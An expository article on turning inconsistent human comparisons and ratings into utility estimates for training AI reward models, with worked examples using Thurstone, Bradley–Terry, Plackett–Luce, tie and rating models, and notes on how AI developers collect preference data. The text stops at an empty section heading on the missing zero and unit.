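# Learning human utilities from noisy comparisons and ratings

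## What is measured and how people are asked

Learning utilities from noisy answers means working out how much a person wants each of several things when her answers to the same question vary. Suppose a woman compares two replies that an AI assistant has drafted for a tenant with a leaking ceiling. Reply A is a blunt four-line letter to the landlord, and reply B is longer and apologises twice. On Monday she prefers A. A week later she sees the same two replies, doesn't remember her first answer, and prefers B. Because her answers contradict each other, a researcher has to combine them with many others like them to get a more stable estimate of how much she values each reply.

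In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that every judgment draws on an impression that fluctuates, so how often people choose one thing over another measures how far apart the two are. He applied the idea to opinions as well as sensations, asking students which of two crimes was more serious. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. People in their experiments chose between video clips, a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. A network learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted these choices, and its scores served as the reward.

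The approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to optimize a chosen objective. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert points out that these mixed origins cause trouble because each field has its own idea of what a preference is.

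### Terms

A preference is an ordering of options by how much a person wants them. A person prefers reply A to reply B if they would rather the assistant sent A. A utility is a number that represents how much the person wants an option. If only the order of the numbers matters, utility is ordinal, and scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three replies carry the same information as scores of 1, 2 and 300. If the distances between the numbers matter too, utility is cardinal, and the second set of scores, unlike the first, describes someone who would give up a great deal to get the top reply. Preference strength is the distance between the utilities of two options.

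Developers eventually need to know the distances between options, meaning how strongly people prefer one to another. An assistant serves many people, and its developer will at some point have to choose between a habit that mildly pleases nine of them and one that a tenth badly needs. Counting nine rankings against one does not settle that choice, because rankings do not measure how much each person cares.

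Noise is the part of a person's answer that varies when they are asked the same question repeatedly and their utilities stay the same. For example, someone who wants A might select B by accident. An annotator is a person who compares or rates an AI system's outputs, for pay or on request, such as a contractor who rates a chatbot's reply five out of seven.

Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree. For example, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) presents 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions and reports agreement of around 80% in a second, double-blind check of 5% of them, or about 67 pairs. With so few pairs, sampling error alone could move that figure by ten points either way, and two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

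Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to. An annotator who always picks the longer reply is perfectly reliable, but her choices measure length even if she was asked which reply is more helpful. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A model that gives reply A an 80% chance of being chosen in each of a hundred pairs is well calibrated if people choose A in about eighty of them.

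### Three sources of inconsistency

The woman with the two letters may have contradicted herself through random error. Her utilities for A and B are close, so small things such as fatigue or which sentence caught her eye can change her answer. The question itself can also bias answers systematically, for example if people favour whichever reply appears first on the screen. When the answers come from several annotators, they may contradict one another because they want different things, even if each person is consistent.

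These causes can produce the same pattern in the data. Suppose three populations each have many annotators who answer independently, and everyone sees reply A first. In every population, 70% choose A, and two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, because the chance that both choose A or both choose B is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3.

| What produces the answers | Share choosing A | Two people agree | One person agrees with herself on a second asking | Share choosing A when B stands first |
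|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and errs at random | 70% | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Nobody cares, and each person picks the reply that stands first with probability 0.7 | 70% | 58% | 58% | 30% |
| 70% of people firmly want A and 30% firmly want B | 70% | 58% | 100% | 70% |

Agreement between annotators, the figure that makers of preference data most readily report, therefore cannot distinguish the three populations. Asking the same person the same question twice identifies the population with firm but differing preferences, and swapping the order of the options identifies the one that chooses by position.

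Collecting more answers reduces random error but not a constant bias from the question, which affects every answer equally and can be detected only by changing the question. When people's preferences differ, they need separate estimates. In the third population, averaging would give a mild preference for A that nobody has.

The woman could also really change her mind within a week. Lambert notes that preferences drift both during and after labelling. Researchers can separate drift from random error by repeating a question several times, but not by repeating it once, because only drift accumulates over time.

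### Question formats

The simplest format is the pairwise choice, which shows a person two options and asks which they prefer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators saw a query and two research reports side by side under neutral labels, and had to choose one, with no option for a tie. Under the guidelines, annotators noted what the query called for, read each report in full without comparing, reread the two together on four dimensions, and only then chose and wrote down their main reason. This procedure guards against people deciding after a few paragraphs, but the considered judgment it produces, based on four set dimensions, may differ from a hurried reader's.

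In a graded comparison, annotators also say how much better the winner is. Lambert describes a five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which Anthropic used for early versions of its assistant Claude. An annotator who sees no difference can report a tie on the five-point scale, but on the eight-point scale she has to pick a side, and nobody reading the data can tell her answer from a real weak preference.

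In a rating task, instead of comparing options, a person scores a single one, for example by giving a short answer about Paris four out of five. Scores are quick to collect, but they depend on what each person means by a four.

In a ranking, the person puts several options in order. A ranking of *K* options implies *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise answers, so ranking four options gives six. These answers are not independent, because one careless placement can make several of them wrong. In best–worst choice, the person picks only the best and worst options in a set. With four options, this settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

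Choices between gambles are meant to measure cardinal utility directly. A researcher assigns the woman's favourite reply a utility of 1 and her least favourite a utility of 0, then asks her to choose between a third reply for certain and a lottery that gives her the favourite with probability *p* and the least favourite otherwise. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, the third reply has a utility of 0.7.

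A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947 justifies this step. It requires that a person can compare any two options (completeness); that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity); that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed (continuity); and that mixing two options with the same third one does not change their order (independence). Someone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Lambert holds that essentially none of the conditions is met in RLHF, because preferences change over time, depend on framing, become circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that are lost in a single number. Circular preferences that come from random error are a minor problem, since a model that includes noise allows for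 some. Dependence on framing is more serious, because it means there may be no single utility function to find.

Commercial products also collect cruder answers, such as a thumbs up or down on one reply, or a pick from a grid of generated images. A few research projects collect more detailed answers by having people mark individual words as good or bad, or write a critique. Lambert finds these harder to collect and little used in practice.

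### From answers to a training signal

A developer first collects records that each contain a prompt, the reply an annotator chose and the reply she rejected. The developer then trains a neural network, the reward model, to assign a single number to each prompt and reply. Training raises the number for chosen replies and lowers it for rejected ones until the difference between the two predicts the choice. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their utilities. The assistant then writes new replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

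Annotators don't have to read those new replies, so any consistent error in their original answers carries over into the scores and then into the assistant's behaviour. According to Lambert, almost everyone collapses graded answers into "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which loses the distinction between "much better" and "slightly better". He also objects that developers train a reward model to predict choices when their goal is a good assistant, because predicting choices well does not guarantee one.

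Some designs record more of people's judgments. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns assistants that handle personal information, collected a pairwise preference, yes-or-no labels for whether each reply leaks something sensitive or omits something the task needs, and a written reason. In one version of the reward, the scoring model is given the human annotations for the prompt. In the other, a reward model learns from annotations across the whole training set and then scores without them. Both versions score every pair in a group of new replies from −2 to +2, and a reply's reward is its average margin over the others. A reply that beats one rival by 2, beats another by 1 and loses to a third by 1 gets a reward of 2/3. The median number of annotators per prompt was only two. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority and no way to tell whether one made a mistake or they want different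 things.

### Collection at AI developers in 2026

Lambert calls the collection and processing of human preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Few developers of open models release this data along with the method behind it, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. He says a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over several batches, and that the buyer discards much of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want.

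Leaked documents give the closest recent view of how a large developer collects ratings. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian summary of the investigation, reports that each set has four replies, rated from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported that Anthropic confirmed human review for users who opt in, and that Google tells users of its Gemini assistant that people review some saved chats.

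A mark out of seven in Project Lily probably measures how well a reply fits OpenAI's standard as the contractor understands it, rather than the contractor's own preference. The guides direct reviewers against flattery, emojis and claims to human experience, so a contractor who likes emojis should still mark them down. The marks don't measure truth either, since reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relays one contractor's complaint that the guidelines shift often and have contradicted one another. If the guidelines change like this, a careful reviewer can give the same reply a 5 one week and a 3 the next without any random error.

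Some raters don't give their own considered judgment. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand people, and found that employers had dismissed several for using an AI model to do the work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst reply. These few anonymous accounts don't show how common such behaviour is. They matter for the choice of statistical model because random answers pull results towards an even split, while deliberately reversed answers pull them towards the wrong answer.

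Developers and researchers have automated part of the judging. No one needs to ask for a preference when code can check a reply, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Lambert reserves preferences for cases with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Automatic checks can also produce comparisons. The public dataset Code-Preference-Pairs contains working programs, each paired with a copy that had bugs deliberately added.

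AI models also label preference data or filter the labels people give. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) took four public collections of preferences, had a large language model judge each pair against explicit criteria, and discarded every pair on which the model contradicted the existing label. This filter removes careless errors, but it also removes sound human judgments that the model did not share, and it makes the remaining data look more consistent than the people who labeled them were.

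Outsiders can't easily tell how far AI feedback has replaced human feedback, and Lambert lists the balance between the two among the field's open questions. There is still demand for human comparisons. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

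Replacing the annotator with a model does not eliminate inconsistent answers. *RightDiff* (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its judgment, ran it eight times on each pair, and set aside 5,000 pairs that it judged correctly two to six times.

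## Models that turn inconsistent answers into utilities

Statisticians turn inconsistent answers into utilities by assuming that each option has a fixed utility, which people judge with a random error each time they are asked. These errors explain why answers contradict each other, and Thurstone proposed that more frequent contradictions indicate that the options' utilities are closer together.

Suppose the woman judging letters for the tenant gets a third draft, reply C, which quotes the housing regulations at length. A researcher shows her each pair ten times, far enough apart that she forgets her earlier answers. She picks A over B eight times, B over C seven times and A over C nine times. The researcher wants to give each reply one number so that the three numbers together account for all thirty answers.

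### Utility plus error

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be her utilities for the three replies. Each time she looks at A, she responds to *a* plus an error, and each time she looks at B, to *b* plus another error. She picks A if

*a* + error on A > *b* + error on B,

which is the same as

error on B − error on A < *a* − *b*.

In the random utility model, the probability that a person picks A over B is the probability that the difference between two random errors falls below *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the utilities of the two options. If the utilities are equal and the errors follow the same distribution, she picks A half the time. As *a* rises further above *b*, the probability approaches one. To infer the difference in utility from how often she picks A, the researcher has to assume a shape for the error distribution.

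### Thurstone's normal errors

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. His complete formula for two items is

*a* − *b* = *x* √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors on the two items, *r* is the correlation between the errors, and *x* is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the observed proportion of choices. For 80%, *x* is 0.84. The correlation matters because a generous mood may raise her opinion of both replies, while a striking contrast may make her opinions of them differ more.

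The complete formula has too many unknowns for small experiments. Thurstone calculated that it needs at least five items, even if *r* is the same for every pair. He therefore described a series of simplifications, of which the last, Case V, assumes uncorrelated errors with equal standard deviations. If that common standard deviation is the unit of measurement, the formula shrinks to

*a* − *b* = 1.414 *x*.

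For the three replies, Case V puts A 1.19 above B, B 0.74 above C, and A 1.81 above C. The first two distances sum to 1.93, which is close to the third. This agreement wasn't guaranteed, because the three frequencies are separate observations. A single scale can fit all three only if the distances roughly add up.

Thurstone derived the law for one person judging each pair many times. He then extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, and *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies Case V this way. The extension adds the assumption that opinions in the group also follow a bell curve. Thurstone considered this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way". A population in which 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B is split in this way, but Case V would still return a modest distance between A and B.

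### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure with a different error distribution. The probability of picking A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)),

where exp is the exponential function. The odds of A, meaning the chance that she picks A divided by the chance that she picks B, are then exp(*a* − *b*), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is simply *a* − *b*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the model for chess tournaments in the 1920s, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

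It is often handier to give each reply a positive weight, the exponential of its utility. With α = exp(*a*), β = exp(*b*) and γ = exp(*c*), the formula becomes

P(A over B) = α / (α + β).

The errors that produce this formula follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail. The probability of an error below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). Deriving the formula from this distribution takes three steps.

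1. Adding the utility *a* shifts the curve, so the probability that A's noisy utility is below *x* is exp(−α exp(−*x*)). Differentiating gives its density at *x*, which is α exp(−*x*) exp(−α exp(−*x*)).
2. If A's noisy utility is exactly *x*, she picks A whenever B's falls below *x*, which has probability exp(−β exp(−*x*)).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of *x* gives the integral of α exp(−*x*) exp(−(α + β) exp(−*x*)). Substituting *t* = exp(−*x*) turns this into the integral of α exp(−(α + β)*t*) from zero to infinity, which equals α / (α + β).

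Lecture notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, give a shorter derivation, using the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal spread follows the logistic distribution. They also keep the spread in the formula as a scale factor that multiplies the utility difference. Setting the factor to 1, as here, expresses utility in units of the person's noise.

Each choice of error distribution has a psychological explanation. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) relays an argument from 1967 in which an impression arises from many small stimuli. Thurstone's model follows if the impression is the average of these stimuli, which makes the errors normal, and the Bradley–Terry model follows if it is the strongest of them. The two models usually give very similar results, as Hamilton and colleagues note, so there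 is no need to settle which explanation is true before fitting one.

They also collect about two dozen other derivations. One of the most useful, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1955, starts from the rule that the odds of A over C should equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the rule holds for all items only if each item has a number and the log-odds for any pair is the difference between their numbers.

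The three replies nearly obey this rule:

| Pair | Frequency | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B over C | 7 of 10 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| A over C | 9 of 10 | 9 | 2.20 |

The first two log-odds sum to 2.23, and the third is 2.20. This is weak evidence for the model. When each pair is asked about only ten times, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 1.5 in either direction, so a gap of 0.03 is partly luck, and a much larger one would not have refuted the model.

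### Fitting the scores

Because the three log-odds do not add up exactly, no set of utilities reproduces all of them, and the researcher needs a compromise. Maximum likelihood picks the utilities under which the observed answers were most probable. The probability of all thirty answers, the likelihood, is

P(A over B)⁸ × P(B over A)² × P(B over C)⁷ × P(C over B)³ × P(A over C)⁹ × P(C over A).

Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so the researcher can fix one utility at will, here *c* = 0. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives a simple condition: each reply's expected number of wins must equal its observed number. Reply A won 17 of its 20 comparisons, so

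10 P(A over B) + 10 P(A over C) = 17,

and likewise for B with 9 wins and C with 4. The solution is *a* = 2.22 and *b* = 0.84. Under these values she would pick A over B 79.8% of the time, B over C 69.8% and A over C 90.2%, each within a fifth of a percentage point of what she did.

Thurstone's model gives nearly the same utilities in a different unit. Fitting the three Case V distances by least squares puts A 1.85 and B 0.70 above C, and multiplying both numbers by 1.2 gives almost exactly the Bradley–Terry values.

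The condition on wins also means that the fitted utilities depend only on each reply's total number of wins. Suppose she had picked A over B nine times, B over C eight times and A over C eight times. The totals are still 17, 9 and 4, so the fit returns the same utilities. But the log-odds are now 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39, and the first two sum to 3.58, while the third is only 1.39. A researcher can't tell this person from the first one by the fitted scores alone, and has to compare the fitted and observed frequencies for each pair.

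No formula gives the solution directly for more than two items, so a computer approaches it by repetition. Zermelo's algorithm starts with any positive weights and updates them in turn. For reply A the update is

new α = 17 / (10/(α + β) + 10/(α + γ)).

In general, it divides an item's wins by a sum over its opponents, in which each term is the number of comparisons with that opponent divided by the two weights added together. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same condition into a different update:

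new α = (8β/(α + β) + 9γ/(α + γ)) / (2/(α + β) + 1/(α + γ)).

The numerator now contains A's wins over each opponent and the denominator its losses. Both algorithms reach the same answer. Starting from equal weights, and converting the weights back to utilities with C at zero, they proceed as follows:

| Passes through the three replies | Zermelo: *a* | Zermelo: *b* | Newman: *a* | Newman: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
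| 1 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 2.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.94 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.92 | 2.21 | 0.84 |
| Final value | 2.22 | 0.84 | 2.22 | 0.84 |

The difference in speed does not matter for three replies, but it grows with the amount of data. In Newman's simulations of 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's algorithm needed 1,270 passes on average and Newman's needed 12. On 247,531 real judgments of which of two photographed people looked older, they needed 911 and 22. Newman's algorithm was faster on every dataset he tried, but these tests do not prove that it always will be. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) addresses that question.

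### Standard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. For the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls from its peak. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, gives the information in one comparison as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of the two answers. A comparison whose two answers are equally likely contributes 0.25, and one that a person would answer the same way 99 times in 100 contributes about 0.01.

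The ten comparisons of A with B contribute 10 × 0.798 × 0.202 = 1.61, those of B with C contribute 2.11, and those of A with C contribute 0.89. To combine them, the researcher arranges them in a matrix with one row for *a* and one for *b*:

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.61 + 0.89 = 2.50 | −1.61 |
| *b* | −1.61 | 1.61 + 2.11 = 3.72 |

Inverting the matrix gives variances of 0.56 for *a* and 0.37 for *b*, so the standard errors are 0.75 and 0.61. The difference *a* − *b* has a standard error of 0.67. The ten direct comparisons of A with B alone would have given 0.79. The improvement comes from the twenty comparisons with C, which compare A and B indirectly.

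These errors are large. A 95% interval for *b* runs from −0.36 to 2.04, so thirty answers do not establish that she prefers B to C. The interval for *a* − *b* runs from 0.06 to 2.69, so her true rate of picking A over B could be anywhere from 52% to 94%. Halving the width of the intervals would take four times as many answers. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If she remembers her last answer and repeats it, ten answers contain less information than ten independent ones, and the intervals come out too narrow.

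Thurstone's approach long lacked a method for putting confidence intervals on Case V scale values. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* reports that some researchers gave up the simple analysis for this reason, so it uses simulated paired-comparison experiments to estimate the size of the errors.

### Replies that never lose

Suppose she had picked A in all twenty of its comparisons. Any increase in *a* would make that result more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of *a* would be infinite. The data would still determine the distance between B and C, which would remain 0.85.

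*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states a condition that the mathematician Lester Ford worked out in 1957. The estimates are all finite if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. An undefeated item breaks this condition because no other item has beaten it. Ten good replies that never lost to any of ten bad ones also break it, even if every reply has both wins and losses. The condition also fails if the items fall into two groups that were never compared with each other.

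Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each winner to each loser, the condition requires a path along the arrows from every item to every other. When the condition fails, Butler and Whelan use these paths to find what can still be estimated. If paths run both ways between two items, the data determine a finite difference between their scores. If a path runs only one way, the item at its start has an estimated 100% chance of beating the other. If there is no path between them, the data are compatible with any probability. Their procedure first sorts the pairs into these cases, then fits finite scores where they exist.

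Many researchers discard the items that cause trouble. Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a dataset on dominance and a few faces from the photograph data. This is harmless when testing an algorithm, but it's a poor policy for someone looking for the best reply, since a reply that never lost would be discarded.

A prior solves the problem without discarding anything. It is an assumption, made before seeing the answers, that very large utilities are unlikely. Newman recommends assuming that an item's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is mathematically the same as adding two imaginary comparisons for each item, one win and one loss against an average opponent. Every item then has at least one win and one loss, and paths through the imaginary opponent connect all the items.

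With twenty wins out of twenty for A, this prior puts A 3.57 above C and B 0.72 above C. The estimate for A is finite, but the answers establish only that A is far ahead, and the size of its lead depends heavily on the prior. If each item is instead given a single imaginary comparison that counts as half a win and half a loss, A comes out about 4.2 above C.

Other priors work in a similar way. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) places a gamma distribution on the weights, which amounts to adding one constant to the numerator of Zermelo's update and another to the denominator. The paper also gives a method for randomly sampling utilities that remain plausible given the answers. The spread of the samples shows the remaining uncertainty, even when an infinite estimate makes the usual standard errors fail. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry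 models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) applies a small penalty to the likelihood for the same purpose, including in models that allow ties.

### Rankings and best–worst choices

The Gumbel derivation extends to any number of options. With three replies on the screen, she picks A if both B and C fall below A's noisy utility, and the same integral gives

P(A from A, B and C) = α / (α + β + γ).

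With the fitted weights of 9.17, 2.32 and 1, she would pick A 73% of the time, B 19% and C 8%. This is Luce's choice model, which the psychologist Duncan Luce derived in 1959 from an axiom rather than from assumptions about errors. The axiom implies that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available, so removing C should leave A about four times as likely to be chosen as B.

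The axiom fails for near-duplicates. If the researcher adds a copy of A with one comma changed, the copy also has a weight of 9.17, and B's predicted share drops from 19% to 11%. A person would presumably pick B as often as before and split her remaining choices between the two versions of A. Sets of replies sampled from one AI model often contain near-copies, so this failure matters when annotators choose from four replies at a time.

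The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. She picks the best of all the options, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. The probability that she ranks the replies A, B, C is

α / (α + β + γ) × β / (β + γ) = 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.51.

So even with these fairly clear preferences, she would produce her most likely ranking only about half the time. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) notes that Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options, and it extends its fitting results for Bradley–Terry to Plackett–Luce. Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of four replies as three successive choices. Splitting the ranking into six pairwise answers and treating them as independent is simpler, but it overstates how much information the ranking contains and makes the standard errors too small.

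There are two common models for best–worst choices. In the sequential model, the respondent picks the best option with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the worst of the rest with probability inversely proportional to its weight. In the maximum-difference model, the respondent considers every possible pair of a best and a worst option at once, and the probability of each pair is proportional to the best option's weight divided by the worst option's. With three options, a best–worst choice fixes the whole ranking, so both models can be compared directly with Plackett–Luce. The sequential model gives A best and C worst a probability of 51%, the same as Plackett–Luce, while the maximum-difference model gives 56%. An analyst would therefore get slightly different utilities from the same answers depending on which model she assumes.

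### Ties and the order on the screen

When annotators can report a tie, the crudest solution is to count it as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan point out that this breaks the model's statistical assumptions but works well in practice for estimating the scores. This method cannot predict how often ties occur.

The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 adds a threshold. A person reports a preference only if the noisy difference between the options exceeds it, and otherwise calls a tie:

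P(A over B) = α / (α + θβ), with θ greater than 1.

The threshold is the logarithm of θ. Davidson's model of 1970 instead gives the tie a weight of its own, proportional to the square root of αβ:

P(tie) = 2ν√(αβ) / (α + β + 2ν√(αβ)).

Newman explains ν as the odds of a tie between evenly matched options.

Both models make ties most common between equals, but they disagree about distant pairs. Suppose a person calls a tie between two equally good replies a third of the time, which corresponds to θ = 2 and ν = ½. For replies A and C, at the fitted distance of 2.22, the predictions are:

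| Model | Picks A | Tie | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no ties allowed | 90% | – | 10% |
| Rao–Kupper | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Davidson | 69% | 23% | 8% |

Under Davidson's model, the odds between A and C stay at 9 to 1 among the answers that are not ties, so a researcher who discards ties still estimates the same distance between their utilities. Under Rao–Kupper, those odds rise to 16 to 1 because the annotator tends to call a tie when noise has nearly cancelled her preference, so discarding ties exaggerates the distance. A researcher can check which model suits a group of annotators by looking at how often they call ties on pairs whose utilities are far apart.

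The same kind of extension handles a preference for whichever reply comes first. In a model that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977, the first reply's weight is multiplied by a constant *t*:

P(A over B, A shown first) = *t*α / (*t*α + β).

If people have no preference between the replies but pick the first one 70% of the time, the two weights are equal and *t* is 7/3. The fit can recover *t* only if the researcher varied the order. If everyone saw A first, the answers determine only the product *t*α/β, not *t* or α/β separately.

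### Ratings

To allow for annotators who use a rating scale differently, the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, gives each of them her own thresholds. It belongs to item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models answers to test questions. Applied to ratings of replies, it gives the probability that an annotator awards reply A a mark of *k* or higher as

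P(mark of at least *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*a* − τₖ))).

Here τₖ is the utility at which she has a 50% chance of awarding at least *k*, and *s* measures how sharply her marks respond to quality. The probability of a mark of exactly four is the probability of at least four minus the probability of five.

Two annotators can agree completely about the three letters and still give them different marks. Suppose both rate the letters out of five with *s* = 1, but the lenient one has thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1 for marks of two to five, and the strict one has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The lenient annotator gives reply B an average mark of 4.0, while the strict one gives B 2.5 and the better reply A only 3.5. If only the strict annotator rated A and only the lenient one rated B, a plain average of marks would put B ahead. The graded response model corrects for this if the two have rated some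 of the same replies or if other annotators link them. Without such links, nobody can tell a strict annotator from one who received bad replies, which is the rating version of Ford's problem.

If an annotator marks replies thumbs up or thumbs down, comparing two of her marks entirely removes the effect of her strictness. When she likes exactly one of two replies, A and B, the probability that she liked A is α / (α + β), whatever her threshold, provided that *s* = 1. Hamilton and colleagues trace this result to a 1978 paper by David Andrich, who derived the Bradley–Terry model from the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory.

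The same method works for graded comparisons, with the thresholds applied to the difference *a* − *b* instead of to *a*. With three categories (A, tie, B) and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao–Kupper model. Fitting thresholds keeps the gradations that most developers discard.

### The reward-model loss

A table of scores works for three letters that one person has compared thirty times, but it can't score replies that nobody has seen yet, which is necessary for judging an AI assistant. A reward model replaces the table with a function that computes the score from the text. In the simplest case, which the Stanford slides present first, the function is a weighted sum of measured features such as length or politeness, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. With a neural network, the score *r*(*x*,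 *y*) depends on the prompt *x* and the reply *y* in more complicated ways, but the likelihood has the same form.

Training minimises a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, chosen reply) − *r*(*x*, rejected reply))))].

The expression in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. The sum of the losses over a dataset is the negative log-likelihood, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation.

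For the thirty answers about the letters, a model that scores all replies equally has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. The fitted utilities reduce it to 0.479. This is the lowest loss possible for a model that gives each letter a single score, because the woman gives different answers to the same question and no scores can assign high probability to both. A reward model's lowest possible loss therefore depends on how consistent its annotators are, and a loss of 0.479 could come from a perfect model of an inconsistent person or a mediocre model of a consistent one.

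Each comparison raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the opposite answer. If the model gave the chosen reply a 90% chance, the change has size 0.1. If it gave that reply a 10% chance, the change has size 0.9. A mistaken answer on an easy pair therefore moves the scores far more than a correct one, which is why some researchers use losses that allow for wrong labels.

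Most preference datasets for AI contain each reply in only one pair and each pair only once. If each reply had its own separate score, every chosen reply would be undefeated and Ford's condition would fail everywhere. The network avoids this problem because its parameters are shared across replies, so what it learns from one apologetic letter affects the score of every other. But a network large enough to memorise the training pairs can still drive the loss towards zero by pushing the scores of chosen and rejected replies ever further apart, even for pairs on which the annotator would have answered differently a week later. Developers limit this by stopping training early or by penalising large scores, which acts as a prior.

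Direct preference optimisation (2023) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It scores a reply by taking the log-probability of that reply under the assistant being trained, subtracting its log-probability under the original model, and multiplying the difference by a constant. Training on comparisons therefore adjusts the assistant directly, but still assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

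## What theory says comparisons can and cannot reveal

The standard errors in the thirty-answer example would shrink if the researcher asked more questions, but some quantities would stay unknown however many she asked, because different utilities can produce the same answers. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

### From choice frequencies to distances

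If the woman judging the letters made no errors, she would pick A over B, B over C and A over C every time. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), an economic analysis of random choice, shows that utility differences play no role when choices between distinct options are deterministic. Noise-free comparisons therefore give only the order of the letters. The distances between their utilities become measurable because her choices are sometimes inconsistent.

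The size of those distances depends on which error distribution the researcher assumes, most of all for lopsided pairs:

| Assumed errors | Gap implied by a 90% choice | Gap implied by a 99% choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 2.20 | 4.60 | 2.09 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 1.28 | 2.33 | 1.82 |

The two rows use different units, so only the ratios are comparable. The two error assumptions can still lead to opposite decisions. For example, a change to the assistant might improve two of the woman's letters by the 90% gap each and worsen a third by the 99% gap. The loss outweighs the combined gains under logistic errors (4.60 to 4.39) but not under normal errors (2.33 to 2.56).

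In principle, a third reply can help to decide between the logistic and normal distributions. If a person picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the logistic model predicts that she picks A over C 98.8% of the time, and the normal model predicts 99.5%. Telling these apart would take about a thousand comparisons of A and C, even if the researcher knew the other two frequencies exactly. If the researcher allows any error distribution, three replies can't test the model. Whenever A beats C more often than A beats B and more often than B beats C, some distribution makes the utility difference between A and C equal the sum of the other two differences.

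### The missing zero and the missing unit

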